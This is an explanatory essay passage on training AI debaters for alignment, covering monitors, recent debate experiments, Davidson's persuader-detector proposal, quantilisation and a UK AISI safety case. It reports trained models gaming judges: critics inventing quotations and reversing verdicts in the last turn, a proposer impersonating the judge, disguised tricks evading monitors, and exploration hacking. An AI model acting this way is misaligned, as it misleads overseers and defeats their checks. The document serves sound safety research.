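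A monitor can fail in the same way. Suppose it catches a trick 95% of the time in its plain form, but only 20% when the debater words it as a technical remark. If 80% of the tricks are plain at first, the monitor catches 80% overall. When software removes every flagged passage, the disguised version reaches the judge more often and earns more reward. Once the debater uses only the disguised version, the same monitor catches 20%, so its error rate before training was a poor guide to its error rate afterwards.

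This can happen even if the trainers leave flags out of the reward formula. A judge who sees a flag before voting will tend to vote against the flagged debater, and the verdict determines the reward. Training therefore pressures debaters to avoid flags unless the trainers both hide the flags from the judge and leave them out of the reward.

A dubious-strategy challenge can adapt to new tricks because the opponent is also learning and benefits from exposing them. However, the opponent may first learn to make false accusations.

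### Debate training in 2026

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported that training debaters significantly improved judges' accuracy, which earlier attempts had not done. Their debaters argued for assigned answers. Two experiments published in the summer of 2026 let the system choose its own answer, to test whether debate training improves the answers themselves.

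*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, July 2026) describes training debaters on competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, played both roles. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and the judge's verdict on the solution determined both rewards. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic spoke last. The judge was either a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model.

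The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate produced better solutions than training without a critic, but worse ones than training on the true answers. With the stronger judge, which was nearly perfect from the start, the methods produced solutions of similar quality.

During training, the solutions improved but the verdicts got worse. In the longer debates, the weaker judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to say at first that a solution appeared correct, then call it incorrect in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly.

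The proposer could keep improving because training compared its eight attempts at a question with one another. If the judge accepted 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a correct solution would still earn more than average. But anyone relying on the judge to decide whether to trust a particular solution would reject most correct ones. Wells and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they come from one random seed and the team had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for training without a critic.

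Kenton and colleagues published a more encouraging result in August. Their model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. It voted eight times on each debate, and each player's reward was their share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Neither the judge nor the reward used the true answers.

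| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on problems outside the training set | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The 2.1-point gain is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The critic's effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of her solutions, and the judge's evaluations eventually shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, she did not develop these habits, and the judge's verdicts remained informative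 for much longer.

Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the data. They concluded that learning to fool a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. If so, a debater that learns to get past a safeguard on a few questions could soon do the same on many others.

The two experiments differ on whether debate training reduces or worsens judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and limited critics to 150 words. The other experiment allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, or more than 500 words. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most, but the word limit was probably important, since Bob won nearly every debate without one.

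### Rules, replies and untrained critics

The word limit worked like a taboo backed by a penalty, but Kenton and colleagues also tried something closer to an unenforced taboo. One version of Bob's instructions called him an "Honest Broker", told him to confirm correct solutions and warned him against misleading the judge. Another told him to give the strongest evidence against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later, and he ended up nitpicking under both versions. A rule that appears only in a debater's instructions may therefore have little effect once training rewards breaking it. Alice likewise learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, because solving the problems correctly earned more reward.

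A rule about form can also do harm. In training without a critic, the researchers made Alice write short, numbered steps, which they hoped would be easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than it did without the rule.

The closest thing to a dubious-strategy challenge was a turn in which Alice replied to Bob, though there was no separate ruling or penalty when Bob made something up. The researchers tested this turn with a weaker judge, which could not reason privately before answering and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. Bob learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the question. When Alice could reply, the judge's verdicts were more robust and her solutions were more accurate, but she also learned to use capital letters and accusatory language.

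Alice spoke last in these debates, whereas the critic spoke last in the July experiment. Wells and colleagues attribute part of their judge hacking to the advantage of speaking last, and suggest having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They also suggest penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can identify a critique as spurious, which would effectively be a dubious-strategy challenge. They had not tested either idea, and said it was unclear whether such patches would lead to a robust protocol or subtler failures would keep appearing. Neither experiment used a monitor.

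Trainers could also leave the critic untrained, so that it never learns to make false accusations. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several outputs and keeping the best. Improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, however, fixed critics did no better than no critic. A fixed critic also can't learn to expose a trick it has never seen.

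How the judge responds to a critic matters even before training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five combinations of models and tasks, and debate improved the judge's classifications in three. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Wells and colleagues' critic learned to win by sounding certain, which works best on a judge that doesn't check the critic's claims.

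### Flags as part of the reward

The argument for subtracting points for every flag is that it gives the debater a reason to stop using a trick. If the monitor's flags affect only an audit, a successful trick keeps its full reward. Suppose a trick gains 0.2 points and each flag subtracts 0.3. If the monitor catches the plain version of the trick 95% of the time, a debater who uses that version loses 0.085 points on average.

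But if the monitor catches the disguised version only 20% of the time, that version still gains 0.14 points. Training then pushes debaters from the plain trick toward the disguised one. The deduction would have to exceed one point to make the disguised version lose points on average. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an honest debater would then lose an average of 0.1 points per fair argument, and might learn to leave out accurate warnings that sound alarming.

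The number of flags could also mislead the trainers. In the earlier example, the monitor correctly flagged 400 of 500 tricks. If training tripled the number of tricks to 1,500 but all of them were disguised, the monitor would correctly flag only 300, and the trainers would see fewer flags despite the increase in tricks.

Experiments with lie detectors suggest that training can produce either honesty or evasion. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes training in which a detector helps to label answers. The paper recommends this only under fairly demanding conditions. The detector should catch more than 90% of lies in the relevant setting, and training should keep the model close to a trusted, honest version of itself. The learning method should not encourage exploration, so that the model has fewer chances to discover lies that the detector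 misses. Trainers should also keep additional monitors out of the labelling process and use them to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

Monitoring rhetoric is a different task from detecting lies, so 90% is only a rough guide. Still, of the four models compared earlier, only Claude Opus 4 passed it, and it did so by flagging most of its input.

A penalty for false quotations belongs in the reward more clearly than a penalty for seeming manipulative. A debater can avoid the quotation penalty only by quoting accurately or not quoting at all, but it can avoid the manipulation penalty by manipulating in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

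### Monitors kept out of training

If trainers don't show a monitor's flags to the judge or use them in the reward, the debater has no direct incentive to avoid being flagged. The trainers can then use the monitor to decide whether to keep or discard the trained debater.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* explains the difference with a search for a French speaker. If someone asks passers-by to translate a phrase, the first person who can do it probably speaks French. But if a poster offers a million pounds to whoever can say a particular sentence in French, the first person to see it will look up the translation, so passing the test no longer suggests that they speak French.

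Suppose 20% of training runs produce a debater that doesn't rely on tricks, and a reserved monitor passes 90% of these debaters and 30% of the others. Of every 100 debaters, 18 good ones and 24 bad ones pass, so choosing one that passes raises the chance of getting a good debater from 20% to 43%. The post also includes a much less favourable case, in which only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is just twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. A pass then raises the probability that a model is aligned to only about 2%.

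The monitor also loses its independence if trainers keep adjusting the training until a debater passes, because they are then training against it by hand, though more slowly than an algorithm would. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it. Which measures trainers keep out affects how well they can measure alignment later and how much retraining will cost.

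A monitor held in reserve also needs different blind spots from the monitors used in training, so it shouldn't be a copy of any of them. Trainers could test this by training a debater against one monitor and measuring how much worse the others become at catching its tricks. A varied panel of judges could help for a similar reason. Carro and colleagues cite work suggesting that diverse juries might make dishonest debaters less likely to win through a judge's systematic errors.

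### Training an AI to deceive on purpose

A reserved monitor may still miss a trick that nobody has seen before. Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposed looking for such tricks deliberately, before a debater can use them:

1. In a secure environment, trainers reward a "persuader" for convincing people of statements that the trainers already know to be true or false. It may manipulate them if that works.
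2. An "analyser" studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms that people can understand.
3. A narrower "detector" learns to recognise those techniques.
4. The persuader tries again, this time against people who have the detector's help. Whatever now works goes back to the analyser.

The process continues until the persuader stops finding new techniques. Trainers then use only the detector, which might warn judges during debates or help set rewards so that other systems learn not to manipulate. To get past the detector, a debater would have to invent a trick that the persuader hadn't found even when trying to deceive people.

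Including true statements lets the trainers see which techniques favor the truth. The detector might show that a certain kind of argument is three times as likely to come from a lying system. If exactly one of two debaters is lying, an undecided judge should be 75% confident that the liar is the one using that argument. Davidson thinks a persuader would eventually learn to use techniques that work better for truths whenever it could, because the detector would count them as evidence of honesty. He also acknowledges that a deceptive system that knew these statistics would try to avoid the incriminating techniques.

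Davidson concedes that the research could do harm if someone leaked a powerful technique before defences were ready. In the comments, Roger Dearnaley compared it with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He pointed out that criminals and politicians could use the techniques too, and asked how anyone could teach the public to resist them without revealing them. Keeping the persuader in a secure environment doesn't solve this, because the analyser's job is to explain the persuader's techniques to people.

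Davidson admits other limits. A persuader might deliberately perform badly if it realised the researchers were trying to improve their defences. Some techniques may be specific to one subject or impossible for people to understand, and a detector that reads individual passages won't catch a system that never says anything good about a group. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked how the method would work in philosophy, where trainers lack a list of statements known to be true and may disagree about what counts as manipulation. Lukas Finnveden replied that habits of reasoning learned on questions with known answers might transfer to questions without them. Dai thought this could help but might miss something distinctive about philosophical reasoning.

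### Stopping short of the most persuasive argument

Barnes's fourth idea, mild optimisation, doesn't require anyone to know what a trick looks like. She suggested it to Filan for cases where debate generally works but the single most persuasive argument is "probably kind of a bug", a way of hacking people.

Quantilisation is one way to do this. The system picks at random from, say, the most persuasive tenth of the arguments that an ordinary, trusted model would write, instead of choosing the most persuasive argument it can find. Suppose one in 1,000 of the trusted model's arguments contains a trick that beats everything else. A system that chose the best of 1,000 such arguments would use the trick 63% of the time, while one that picked at random from the top tenth would use it at most 1% of the time. In general, if a share r of the trusted model's arguments contain a trick and the system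 picks from the top fraction q, at most r/q of its choices will contain it.

Choosing at random from the top tenth of arguments, instead of taking the best, makes debaters less persuasive. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 arguments is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while a random choice from the top tenth is about 1.8 above it. This affects honest debaters too, since the clearest explanation of a difficult point may also be one in 1,000.

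Quantilisation offers little protection against common tricks. If 5% of ordinary arguments already contain an appeal to fear, up to half of the top tenth could contain one. The risk also grows over a debate. If a rare trick has a 1% chance of appearing in each statement, it has nearly a 10% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent statements.

Gould and colleagues found that choosing the best of ten outputs improved accuracy by 20–40%, but in some cases even this modest selection produced judge hacking. Adding rounds of debate reduced the hacking in those cases.

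Trainers could also practise mild optimisation by ending training early, but they would need to know when to stop. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. The researchers could see the peak in accuracy because they had the true answers, which trainers won't have for the questions where people most need debate.

### What the UK safety case assumes

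In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a safety case that sets out what else would have to be true for debate training to make a system safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Here the system does AI research inside a company, and its research agent works in an offline data centre. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements, assumes that a few mistakes wouldn't be disastrous, and has debate training continue while the system is in use.

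One assumption is that human judgement has limited systematic error. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but if judges repeatedly favor a certain kind of false claim, training will reward debaters for making it. The model that imitates the judges must also not add too much systematic error of its own. The institute suggests testing judges on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but warns that the results may not carry over to other subjects and that nobody knows how much error is acceptable.

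Repeating a debate doesn't remove this kind of error. The sketch requires the system's research papers to pass several debates before anyone uses them. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false claim, three debates would all miss only one false claim in 1,000. But if every judge shares a bias that favors a false claim, all three debates could miss it as easily as one.

The institute therefore suggests letting debaters block types of claims that people are likely to misjudge systematically. This would work like a taboo rule that a debater invokes during the debate, so nobody would have to foresee every dangerous subject. The rules would have to prevent dishonest debaters from blocking claims that people judge well.

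The safety case also assumes that training explores enough strategies. A model might avoid a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might withhold a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The institute wants an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing substantial rewards by avoiding certain strategies. One proposed test is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

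When the institute wrote the sketch, there was no reliable way to get such a guarantee. Kenton and colleagues compared debaters from nearby points in training and found that both players had roughly stopped improving after about 40% of the steps. This suggests that training had settled, but the debaters could still have left better strategies untried, as the agents in Guan and Hou's experiment did.

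Mild optimisation conflicts with the need for exploration. The safety case relies on debaters finding nearly the best strategies available, so that a lie rarely survives just because the opposing debater missed the rebuttal. Mild optimisation deliberately leaves some of the strongest strategies unused, including some of those rebuttals. Which approach is safer depends on the size of the judge's systematic errors. Further exploration should help honest debaters find better rebuttals, but if the errors are large, it will also help dishonest debaters find arguments that exploit them.
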